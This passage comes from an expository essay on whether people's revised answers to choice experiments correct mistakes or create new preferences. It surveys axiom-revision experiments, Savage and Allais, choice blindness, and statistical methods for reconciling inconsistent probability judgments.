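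By contrast, only about 11% of subjects accepted the control axioms. When those subjects' choices then broke a control axiom, they dropped the axiom in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%. So subjects were not simply following whatever rule they were shown.

The overall figures combine very different kinds of violation. According to the appendix, 32 of the 41 violations of transitivity came from a single list, in which subjects chose six times between the same gamble and a sure payment that rose from $14 to $16.50. Someone who prefers $15 to the gamble, but the gamble to $15.50, has probably lost track, and 22 of these 32 people corrected their answers to fit the axiom. The consistency violations also mostly reflect wavering, because subjects answered the same question twice. Dominance and independence, the two axioms that people broke most often, account for 56 of the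 59 cases in which someone dropped an axiom. Subjects left nearly half of their violations of these two axioms uncorrected.

Subjects may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left them unresolved in 31% of cases at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and in 40% at their last, a difference that could be chance. In a version that charged them $1 to make their own choices instead of using a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be chance. Subjects may also have misunderstood the explanation, or accepted the rule in general but wanted an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they cannot tell which answer such a person really prefers.

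They also tested independence online with 500 people. Everyone received $7, and one in ten also received a payment based on one of their choices. This time 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite. When people broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. If people revise their choices as often to fit an absurd rule as to fit a sensible one, the revisions are poor evidence that they see violations of the sensible one as mistakes.

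The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). One might expect the opposite if people revised because they had thought the axiom through. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may use the axiom as a guide when a choice is hard. One participant wrote that the choices they had switched back to fit the rule had been the most troubling to make.

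### Checking the result axiom by axiom

Bayle and colleagues obtained the original data and reproduced the main results exactly. They then tested each axiom separately to see whether people changed their choices to fit it more often than to fit its opposite, allowing for many of the answers coming from the same people. People clearly did so for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

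People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, even though consistency failed this test. So few people had accepted the opposite of consistency that there were only seven violations of it for comparison. The null result for independence is more convincing because the larger online experiment also found it.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new, preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited online. Each participant received £1.50 plus winnings that averaged £2.14. Again, more people accepted the axiom (78%) than its opposite (51%). People who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among those who had accepted and broken the opposite rule.

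The difference held up, but online participants corrected their violations of this axiom much less often than the laboratory subjects, who had corrected 71% of theirs on the same measure. Many online participants may not have been reading closely, since half accepted a rule that only 12% of the laboratory subjects had wanted. An analyst who relied on the laboratory figure would greatly overestimate how often people correct themselves.

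Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate the independence axiom are rejecting it, and that people correct fewer violations of complicated axioms because they don't notice the violations. These explanations compete, because someone who doesn't notice that she has broken an axiom has not rejected it. In the original laboratory data, subjects dropped independence in 16% of cases and kept both the axiom and the conflicting choices in 47%. These results fit confusion or fatigue at least as well as rejection.

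### Breaking the axiom into simpler parts

Making the axiom easier to grasp can reduce the confusion. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, divided independence into six simpler axioms and never showed people the general rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, with outcomes stated as the amount available to spend each year from age 65. The only probabilities were 50% and 25%, and the students received some basic training in probability. They earned $40.25 per session whatever they chose.

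Participants faced the same choice in different forms. For example, one screen showed an investment as one chance event leading to another, while a second screen showed the same investment with the overall odds calculated. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26.1% had initially chosen differently on these two screens.

Participants whose answers differed saw both answers together. They had to say whether it made sense to choose the same option in both questions or different ones, and could then change one answer, both or neither. If their choices formed a cycle (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A), they could rank the options or decline to. Roughly half of the opportunities to revise were placebos, in which the answers already agreed.

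Participants who came to both sessions revised 46.0% of the answers that clashed but only 1.9% of those that agreed, so an invitation to reconsider was not enough by itself to make them change an answer. By the end of the second session, contradictions between forms of a question had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular choices had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%. These figures come from several rounds of reconsideration, so they are weak evidence of what a single confrontation would do.

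The exception was an axiom that Benjamin and colleagues call "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", which concerns outcomes that might have happened but did not. Contradictions of this axiom did not become rarer, even after people reconsidered their answers repeatedly in both sessions. Perhaps people want to take account of what they might have had, so they have a reason to break the axiom and may see nothing to correct.

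Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a noise model to the answers before and after reconsideration. The estimated error variance fell by 70%, but the researchers found no systematic change in average risk aversion. For a group average, revision may therefore have removed errors that a noise model would have averaged out anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates of the average are imprecise, and a stable average could hide large changes in individuals' stated preferences.

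Participants saw their two clashing answers and a statement that it made sense to give the same one, so they may have guessed that the experimenters wanted agreement. No money depended on their answers, which gave them little reason to resist the hint. The placebo cases can't rule out this influence, because people whose answers already agreed had nothing to fix.

### Including people who never accepted the axiom

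Nielsen and Rehbeck only let people reconsider an axiom if they had first accepted it, so someone who rejected dominance from the start and then violated it had no chance to confirm that she meant to. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore let everyone revise. They also looked for violations that a person might have a reason to stand by, following the economist Itzhak Gilboa's proposal that people should judge the rationality of their own choices.

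The main analysis covers 237 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes and subjects earned €25.95 on average, including €5 for turning up. They first decided whether to let a "choice assistant" apply each of four axioms for them: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They then made 20 choices between pairs of gambles, with two chances to break each axiom. The study had no control axioms.

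Herweg and colleagues picked gambles that might tempt people to avoid regret. In this pair, a randomly drawn ticket decides what both gambles pay:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles pay €30 on 20 tickets. The first pays €9 on 42 tickets and the second on only 38, so the first is better under the dominance axiom. But anyone who chooses the first and draws ticket 90 gets nothing, knowing she would have won €30 with the second. With the second gamble, the most she can miss out on is €21. A person who hates regret could choose the second gamble and stand by it.

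In the revision stage, subjects saw whether they had accepted an axiom, together with all their choices that bore on it and the option the assistant would have picked. They saw this whether or not their answers clashed, and they could change anything. Herweg and colleagues then classified each person's behaviour on each axiom:

- A violation was a **mistake** if the person ended up accepting the axiom and making only choices that fit it.
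- It was **intentional** if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.
- Some behaviour fitted neither description, such as accepting the axiom while continuing to break it.

In 59% of the 948 cases (237 people and four axioms), the person never broke the axiom. Another 16% were unclear. The remaining 240 were clear violations, of which 167 (about 70%) were intentional and 73 (about 30%) were mistakes.

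They also classified people by their behaviour across all four axioms, which gave a clear result for only about 45% of subjects. Of the people they could classify, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke at least one but only by mistake, and 52% intentionally broke at least one. That last group is only about 23% of everyone in the main analysis.

### Why the experiments disagree

Real money does not seem to explain the disagreement. Slovic and Tversky found that people kept their violations and Benjamin and colleagues found that people removed most of them, though both studies used hypothetical choices. The experiments with real money are split in the same way.

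A more likely reason is that the subjects were responding to different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented axioms as patterns of coloured circles, which didn't show why anyone might want an exception. The Osnabrück experimenters presented arguments about two particular gambles, and many subjects read a case for breaking the axiom. Agreeing that shared outcomes should not matter is easier when they are grey circles than when one of them is a large sum that would otherwise have been certain. Subjects who read an argument also had a concrete example, so they may have better understood what following the axiom would involve.

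The two experiments also tested different kinds of choice. The Osnabrück gambles had the structure that Allais used, and the closest match in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment is the test of branch independence. That test used a single pair of choices, and only 22 people who had accepted the axiom broke it. Twelve of them changed their choices to fit the axiom, nine left the conflict unresolved and none dropped the axiom. Twelve people are too few to show that people generally regard the Allais pattern as a mistake.

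The control axioms may have made the real ones look better. Nielsen and Rehbeck needed them to check for obedience, but an ordinary rule is bound to look sensible beside its opposite. When Herweg and colleagues ran an experiment in Bonn without the controls, 83% of people accepted dominance (compared with 90% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment), 68% transitivity (83%), 54% consistency (85%) and 40% branch independence (82%). But Herweg and colleagues also changed the diagrams, the explanations and the name "rule", so the control axioms may account for only part of the drop. The two experiments also defined consistency differently. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people broke it by answering one question in two ways, while in Bonn they broke it by treating two gambles differently when the odds were the same but the prizes fell on different tickets.

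The results depend heavily on who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had rejected an axiom at the start, the share of clear violations they classed as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. The table compares their results with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. It gives the share of violations that ended with the person in favour of the axiom, counting only those where the person ended up clearly for or against it.

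| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, people who first accepted the axiom | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 58% | 87% | 55% |
| Transitivity | 93% | 57% | 27% |
| Consistency | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Branch independence | 100% | 38% | 9% |

The comparison is rough, because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted each violation separately while Herweg and colleagues judged everything a person did about an axiom together. But it shows that the difference in whom the studies counted explains only part of the gap. Among people who had accepted the relevant axiom, those in Bonn sided with transitivity, consistency and branch independence much less often. They may have had better reasons not to, since many of the violations in the Ohio experiment look like slips and the Bonn gambles gave people something to regret.

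The way gambles are displayed seems to affect how often people break an axiom more than whether they stand by the violation afterwards. Some of the main Bonn subjects saw a grid of tickets like the one above and others saw lists, and their behaviour did not differ systematically. Herweg and colleagues also showed the same gambles to 112 more people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's simpler format, which lists each gamble's prizes in order and hides how the two gambles line up. Nobody broke dominance in that format, because the better gamble was obvious. But 71% to 87% of the clear violations of the other three axioms were intentional, much as in the main experiment.

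The experimenters also interpreted inaction differently. In both experiments, a person who accepted an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing counted as unresolved. But in Bonn, a person who declined the choice assistant, broke the axiom and changed nothing counted as an intentional violator. Of the 167 intentional violations, 118 came from people who had never accepted the axiom and so could be put in this category without revising anything. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person clicked a button marked "Make Changes" and then corrected it.

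Many of these 118 may well have been deliberate. But a subject may also have declined the assistant because she liked making her own choices, and then left those choices unchanged because she was tired. Herweg and colleagues reply that in the other 49 cases people had accepted the axiom and later dropped it, which takes some effort. Those 49 are the stronger evidence of intention, but there are fewer of them than the 73 mistakes.

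Benjamin and colleagues' question avoids some of this ambiguity because a participant who wants to keep two different answers has to say that it makes sense for the answers to differ.

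## Whether a revised answer corrects a preference or replaces it

When a person revises an answer, she may be correcting a mistaken report of what she wanted all along, or she may have come to want something else. The difference matters to anyone acting for her. If she is correcting a mistake, the analyst can discard the first answer. If her preference has changed, both answers were true when she gave them, and the analyst may have helped create the new preference instead of measuring an existing one.

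People who revise an answer report both corrected mistakes and changed preferences. Benjamin and colleagues had Cornell students reconsider conflicting choices between retirement investments and asked some of them why they had changed an answer. The students picked "I made a mistake when I first chose" in 45.7% of cases and "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" in 38.4%. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the axiom because they take the second to mean that the student now understands her preference better, although read literally it describes a new preference.

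### Savage's second thoughts

The best-known case for correction is Leonard Savage's account of changing his own mind. Over lunch at a 1952 conference in Paris, Allais showed Savage a version of his four gambles with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. Savage preferred A, the certain $500,000, to B. He also preferred D, a 10% chance of $2.5 million, to C, an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these choices broke the sure-thing principle.

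*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) quotes the explanation Savage published two years later. He pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and set aside tickets 12 to 100, which made no difference to either choice. Both choices then came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to D.

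Savage admitted that in one important sense preferences can't be wrong, because they are entirely subjective. To illustrate a "more subtle" sense in which they can, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. Then he reflects that he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and he realizes he has made an error.

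Savage wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory must study the cases where it seems to give the wrong answer, and decide by reflection whether to follow it or keep his first impression. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia finds from Savage's letters about another challenge to the theory that he was also willing to consider a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could provide one.

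### Gilboa's test

Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, proposes a test of rationality that applies to anyone. Behaviour is irrational for a person if she wishes to change it after someone shows her an analysis of it, and rational for her otherwise. New facts don't count, so an investor who regrets buying shares only because the price later fell has not failed the test.

In the talk *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, Gilboa describes rationality as "robustness", meaning that a person still likes her decision and keeps it after hearing the analysis. The same choice can therefore be irrational for one person and rational for another. Choosing D was irrational for Savage, who took it back, but not for Allais, who defended it. Gilboa wants decision theorists to "preach" the classical theory and see whether people change their choices once they understand it. If they do, the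 theory has succeeded as a guide to choosing, even if it describes badly how people choose before they learn it.

A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, objected that this definition makes stubborn people more rational than thoughtful ones. The definition also makes anyone who gives way to every argument irrational, whatever she chose. In the Osnabrück experiment, many people switched after reading an argument against their choices, whether they had followed the sure-thing principle or broken it. If each argument counts as an analysis, both groups of switchers had chosen irrationally. Dietrich and colleagues take Gilboa to mean an analysis based on classical decision theory, but then the test favours that theory from the start.

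Economists who use revised choices to measure welfare need a further assumption, because a person can wish to change a choice without being better off for it. Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer if she had thought everything through and made no errors. Many philosophers use such ideal conditions in their accounts of well-being, but an experiment can only move people partway toward them. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not help, and compare the problem to the economic theory of the second best, in which removing one fault while others remain can make matters worse.

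Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, illustrates how reflection can be one-sided with smokers who, when considering whether they want to quit, may ignore or play down what they get from smoking. More reflection of this kind could take them further from what matters to them. Benjamin and colleagues say they have not validated their assumption, and suggest testing whether people's later real-life choices match their revised answers better than their original ones.

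### Who can tell which answer was wrong

Dietrich and colleagues broke Savage's reasoning into steps to see what error he had corrected. He began with a gut preference for D over C. When he pictured the tickets, he found he preferred C if one of the first 11 came up and was indifferent otherwise, so he inferred that he preferred C overall. He now had two opposite preferences and had to give up the one for D.

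Savage's reasoning did not remove his original preference. Dietrich and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that reasoning can give a person a new attitude but cannot remove an old one. Savage had described something similar when he examined three circular preferences and found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The fact that he had reasoned his way to C was not enough to justify keeping it, since his reasoning started from another gut preference, for the $500,000 over the gamble.

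They could not find a mistake in how he formed the preference for D either. He knew every prize and probability, reasoned without error, and did not act against his better judgment. The frame, meaning the way he pictured the choice, had changed. A person who sees the gambles as percentages compares a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, and the difference seems slight. If the gambles appear as tickets, he compares a 1% chance of nothing with no chance, and the same difference seems large. Likewise, $94 for the radio looks small next to the price of a car and large next to zero. Savage never explained why one comparison was right and the other wrong.

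The tickets also specify which numbers win under each gamble, which the percentages leave open. D could win on tickets 91 to 100 while C still won on 1 to 11. The odds would be the same, but tickets 12 to 100 would no longer all pay the same under both gambles, so Savage could not have set them all aside. He could choose the convenient arrangement because his theory implies that the arrangement does not matter. Someone who hates regret might disagree, because she cares what the other gamble would have paid on the ticket she drew.

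Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage approved of the ticket frame, which is unsurprising because his theory defines preferences over tables of that kind. Savage's account shows how a person can reason her way to satisfying an axiom. But another person could follow every step, notice that her new preference is the opposite of her old one, and lose the new preference. Or she could lose the old preference, then find that it had returned when she went back to the percentages.

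An analyst might hope to find a frame that people generally approve of. Benjamin and colleagues looked for one among the seven ways they had displayed their investments. They thought students might revise towards their answers in the simpler displays, but found no support for this. They also review two older experiments in which people chose between a risky and a safe option, with the outcomes described as lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risk fell between the shares for the separate descriptions. The researcher who ran one experiment treated that result as the preference without the influence of a frame. The team that ran the other thought that if a person's choice changes with the description, what she really prefers can't be inferred from the data.

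Oliver objects more broadly to governments steering people towards what they would supposedly choose on reflection. When someone chooses differently in two settings, behavioural economists tend to call one of the choices an error, and Oliver calls this the "error error". An outsider can't know everything a person wants from a choice, and so can't tell which of the two was mistaken. For example, a pensioner may regret not having saved more when she was young, but she may have forgotten what the money was worth to her then.

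Perhaps neither choice was a mistake, because the setting can change what an outcome is worth. In the Allais choices, certainty may have value of its own because it frees a person from worry, and only the first choice includes a certain option. Oliver also doubts that people have an inner rational self to consult. After reflection, they may give the answers they think the interviewer wants to hear. He notes that when Sarah Lichtenstein explained preference reversals to people who had just made them, most did not want to change their answers.

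Oliver accepts one exception, which he takes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas but picks a box of bananas over a box of apples because she thinks the banana box contains peaches. She has misunderstood her options, so other people can fairly treat the choice as a mistake.

This argument is stronger against an outsider who overrides people's choices than against an analyst who takes a contradiction back to the client and lets her decide. An outsider may also be able to learn more by asking another question than the argument implies. In the 1990 study by Slovic, Tversky and Kahneman, people who reversed their preferences usually preferred a fixed sum of cash to the long shot, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum. That suggests the price was the mistaken answer. But the extra question was also a choice, so the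 answers may have matched the earlier choices only because people approach all choices in a similar way.

### Preferences that people form while answering

A person can correct an answer only if she already had a preference that the answer misreported. Slovic argues that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, someone pricing a bet starts from the prize, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point.

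If people construct preferences as they answer questions, they can also construct one when asked to resolve a contradiction. A client who sees two of her answers side by side has something new to consider, including that they clash. Her revised answer need not match anything she wanted before.

A revised answer may be better even if it is not a more accurate report of an earlier preference. The decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compare measuring constructed preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code", a set of guidelines to protect against common faults in how people form preferences. The official who judged nuclear waste sites had thought of sterility as a social problem in one answer and as a personal loss in another. Counting both in every comparison was an improvement, even if he had held no overall view of sterility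 until the analysts asked.

### Choice blindness

People can also come to express a preference that an experimenter made up. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the faces before asking people to explain their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and that they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call the failure to notice such swaps choice blindness. In a 2012 study, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. They may have noticed more because they already had opinions on those subjects.

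This false feedback can affect what people choose later. Wu cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues in which manipulated preferences for faces carried over into subsequent choices. In a 2013 study, researchers secretly reversed people's answers about their political attitudes, and the participants' voting intentions shifted. These people were defending answers they had never given, so they had not corrected a mistake.

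Wu tried the method on a task that AI developers give to human annotators. He recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of AI-written answers. They picked the better answer in each pair and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. The answer they had chosen was no longer visible.

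One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. But Wu also sorted the explanations by which answer they described, and the results suggest that far fewer than 91% of the swaps led people to adopt the other answer.

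| Explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Among the undetected swaps where the explanation matched one of the two answers, 62% matched the original choice. Those people may have remembered why they chose it or not read the new page closely. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed it at the time without saying so.

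AI models did most of the sorting. Wu reports checking the first round manually, but accepts that more human validation would strengthen the result. His error range for the undetected share, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Wu also did not ask people to choose again, so his experiment shows that they often fail to notice a swap but does not show whether the swap changed their preferences.

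Choice blindness experiments are not direct evidence against asking people to resolve contradictory answers, because the experimenters lied to people about their choices and hid the originals. An honest analyst shows the client two answers that the client really gave, and the client can compare them and reject either one. But the experiments do show that people can explain and defend an answer they did not give if someone tells them it is theirs. An analyst who misreads the notes and tells a client "you said 40" could therefore get a sincere defence of the wrong number.

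### Other reasons for revising

Even when the analyst is honest, a client may revise her answer for reasons that have little to do with what she wants. She may want to please the analyst, or she may dislike looking inconsistent. She may also answer better on a second attempt, whether or not anyone points out the contradiction.

Benjamin and colleagues' placebos were one check on whether students revised their answers to please the experimenters, and students hardly ever changed answers that already agreed. Students could also say that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. They gave this reason for about 1% of revisions and 3% of refusals to revise, whereas it should have been more common for revisions if the wish to please drove them. These self-reports are weak evidence, though, since someone eager to please may not admit it.

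Benjamin and colleagues later noticed that their own materials may have hinted to students that their choices should match. They had told students that they chose one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and they now recommend "and". They had also used the same letters for matching options in different displays. They propose two further placebos. One gives the same letter to options that differ. The other asks people whether they want to change a revised answer back to the original. Someone who revised to please the experimenter might well agree to change it back, while someone who had corrected a mistake should refuse.

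Experimenters can't remove this pressure entirely. Slovic and Tversky pointed out in 1974 that the more fully an experimenter explains an axiom and its appeal, the more strongly subjects may feel they ought to follow it. But if the explanation is too brief, they may not understand what they are accepting or rejecting.

The wish to look consistent is harder to separate from correction, because both lead to answers that agree. Benjamin and colleagues tried to tell them apart by comparing students' answers across the two sessions. A student who only wants her answers to match within a session can change either one, so she might settle on the safer investment in the first session and the riskier one in the second. If revision brings students closer to a lasting preference, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more often than their first answers did.

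Students' final answers matched across the two sessions slightly more often than their first answers did, 72.2% of the time compared with 68.1%. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the share that matched rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The overall increase is very unlikely to be chance, but more than a quarter of the final answers still differed between sessions. A student's answers would also match if she applied the same simple rule both times, whether or not the rule expressed what she wanted. Benjamin and colleagues checked for several such rules and found little sign of them.

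Researchers have measured the effect of a second attempt by asking people the same questions again without giving them any arguments. In experiments that Benjamin and colleagues review, people's choices generally moved closer to expected utility over several rounds, though they usually still departed from it substantially. In some cases, the choices moved closer only when people saw how the gambles turned out.

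In a study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, people made 25 risky choices twice and then had a chance to revise some of them. Revising has an advantage over repeating, because people who face the same choice several times may vary their answers on purpose to spread their bets. A revision cancels the earlier choice, so it leaves little reason to do that. On an index where 1 means full consistency with expected utility, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761 after the revisions, about a quarter of the possible improvement. It might have risen further if people could have revised every choice.

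Herweg and colleagues also conclude from such studies that people who reconsider earlier choices tend to become more consistent with the theory. Some of the improvement after a confrontation may therefore come from choosing a second time, and an experiment without a comparison group can't measure how much. Placebos, which use answers that already agree, don't settle this, because those answers are less likely to contain a slip. A better comparison would show some people only one of their contradictory answers and ask them to choose again. If they changed it as often as people who saw both, seeing the contradiction would have made no difference.

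### Signs of a correction

A corrected answer should last, so an analyst can test a revision by asking the client the original question again some weeks later, without reminding her of the revision. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study kept only part of their improvement. The average number of circular sets of choices per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second, and fell to 0.2 after students reconsidered again. Contradictions between displays also partly returned. Most students saw new sums of money in the second session, so these figures measure whether they stayed consistent, not whether they kept a particular revised answer.

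Persistence alone is not enough, because false preferences for faces also carried over into later choices. It helps if the client can explain what was wrong with her first answer, but people readily invent reasons. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but explained their choices by differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. The analyst therefore needs a reason that can be checked, such as a misread question or a forgotten consequence, rather than a general remark that the new answer "feels right." The official's explanation could be checked, since the analysts could see that his two answers had dealt with different effects of sterility.

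A correction should also not depend on which argument the client read. An analyst could test this by showing some people an argument for changing their first answer and others an argument for changing their second. If both groups settled on the same answer, that would be good evidence of correction. In Osnabrück, people changed their answers in both directions depending on the argument they read, so the arguments probably did more than expose mistakes. A correction should not depend on how the choice is framed either. If Savage had corrected an error, he should have chosen C whether he saw tickets or percentages. By his own account he would have, though he still felt drawn to D when he saw the percentages.

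Finally, a correction should carry over to new questions. Benjamin and colleagues' students began the second session with fewer contradictions between displays than they had at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were new. Baron and colleagues found some carry-over between two ways of rating illnesses. But in both cases, people may simply have learned to make their answers fit together. A stronger test would ask a new question that the client would answer one way based on the original answers and another way based on the revised ones. For example, after the official revised his comparisons, the analysts could have asked him to choose between two new waste sites, one favoured by his original figures and the other by his revised figures. If he picked the second without doing the arithmetic, the analysts would have had a reason to trust the revision that did not depend on his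 wish to be consistent.

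## How an analyst repairs contradictory answers by calculation

An analyst who fears that confronting a client with her contradictions will change what she wants can instead make her answers consistent by calculation, which is known as repair. This may be the only option if the client is no longer available, or if thousands of people answered a questionnaire. But there are many ways to make the answers consistent, and the answers themselves don't determine which to use, so the analyst needs a rule for which answers to change and by how much.

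### Treating answers as measurements

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare the analyst to a surveyor. A surveyor's angles and distances rarely fit together exactly because each contains a small error, so the surveyor uses the laws of geometry to work out a consistent set of positions. The analyst can use the laws of probability in a similar way to reconcile a person's probabilities. The comparison is limited because a surveyor can measure an angle many times and average out the errors, but a person who hears a question twice is likely to remember her first answer.

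Lindley and colleagues describe two ways to use the answers. In the internal approach, the analyst assumes that the person has a consistent set of probabilities, which answering distorts, and tries to recover it. If π stands for the underlying probabilities and *q* for the stated ones, Bayes' theorem gives

p(π | *q*) ∝ p(*q* | π) × p(π)

A candidate set is more plausible if someone who held it would probably give these answers, and if it was already plausible before the person answered. The analyst can simplify the calculation by assuming no prior view about π and independent errors that follow the same bell curve. The best estimate is then the least-squares solution, which is the consistent set with the smallest sum of squared changes to the answers.

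In the external approach, an observer treats the person's answers as evidence about what will happen. Lindley and colleagues work through an example in which someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. The internal approach gives a reconciled probability of 65%, but an observer who considers this person a good forecaster arrives at 77%. In another of their examples, a weather forecaster always says 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one. An observer who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing "60%", even though the forecaster is unsure.

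The external approach works for rain forecasts because the observer can check them against the weather. A client's preferences can't be checked against anything external, so an analyst has to use the internal approach to learn them. But if the client was forming her preferences as she answered, the calculation may produce a consistent set that she has never held.

### Spreading the discrepancy

One of the three researchers estimated how another would eventually die: heart failure 33%, cancer 27%, any other disease 23%, and unnatural causes 12%. These should add up to 100% but come to only 95%. With *n* answers of equal precision, least squares changes each one by the same amount:

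change = (1 − sum of the answers)/*n* = 0.05/4 = 0.0125

If some answers are less precise than others, the analyst should adjust them more. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking the person for a range around each answer and using the width of the range as a measure of the answer's likely error. The analyst then divides the discrepancy among the answers in proportion to their variances, which are the squares of those errors. Suppose the range for "other disease" is twice as wide as each of the other three. Its variance is four times as large, so that answer gets four-sevenths of the missing 5 points and the others get one-seventh each.

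The repaired answers also depend on the scale used to measure changes. An error of two percentage points is more serious for a probability of 3% than for one of 50%, so an analyst may prefer to measure changes in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Compared with measuring in percentage points, this moves answers near 50% more and answers near 0% or 100% less.

The same researcher had also estimated the chances of each disease given a natural death: heart failure 41%, cancer 31% and other disease 28%. These figures make heart failure 1.32 times as likely as cancer, but the original ones make it 1.22 times as likely. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, reconciles all seven answers with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints. He minimizes the largest discrepancy, after an adjustment for the conditional answers, rather than the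 sum of squares.

The table shows the results. Those in the third and fourth rows come from applying the formulas of Lindley and colleagues to the original four answers. The third row uses the imagined range for "other disease".

| Method | Heart failure | Cancer | Other disease | Unnatural causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 33.0% | 27.0% | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Least squares, equal precision | 34.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 13.3% |
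| Least squares, "other disease" less precise | 33.7% | 27.7% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| Least squares on log-odds | 34.9% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 12.4% |
| Nau, all seven answers | 34.3% | 28.2% | 24.3% | 13.3% |

The choice of method makes little difference here because the original answers were nearly consistent. It matters more in another case from the same report, where a subject's probabilities for five causes of death added up to only 83%. Equal adjustments raised each answer by 3.4 points, while the log-odds method raised some by 1 point and one by 6.

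An analyst could also minimize the sum of the absolute changes instead of the sum of their squares. With four equally precise answers, raising each by 1.25 points and raising one by 5 are equally good under this rule, since both total 5 points. If one answer has even slightly less weight than the others, the whole change goes to that answer. Nau warns that the result can be very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

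Extra questions can make the estimate more precise as well as expose contradictions. Lindley and colleagues imagine someone who puts the chance of an energy crisis at 70%. She also puts it at 50% if new solar technology arrives and 80% if it doesn't, and gives the technology an even chance of arriving. Those last three answers imply a 65% chance of a crisis. The reconciled figure is 67%, and it is three times as precise as her direct answer if her errors are independent and the even chance is exact. But she probably had the same considerations in mind each time, so her errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the reconciled figure is only 50% more precise than her direct answer.

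The analyst can't tell from four probabilities that add up to 95% which of them is too low, so someone has to specify how large the errors are and how they are related. The analyst can ask the person, but her judgments about her own errors may also be inconsistent, and reconciling those would require further judgments. Lindley and colleagues accept that this could go on forever unless the analyst assumes consistency at some point. They think it reasonable to assume that a fallible person can find and fix her own inconsistencies in a more reflective mood, perhaps with pencil and paper.

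The analyst could instead ask the person to fix her contradictory answers herself. Lindley and colleagues agree that this would often work, but they argue that a model makes clear what information the task requires. Nau thinks the person who gave the answers should be the one to revise them. He sees calculation as a way to show her consistent alternatives close to her original answers when the constraints are too many or too subtle to keep in mind.

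### The same arithmetic with preferences

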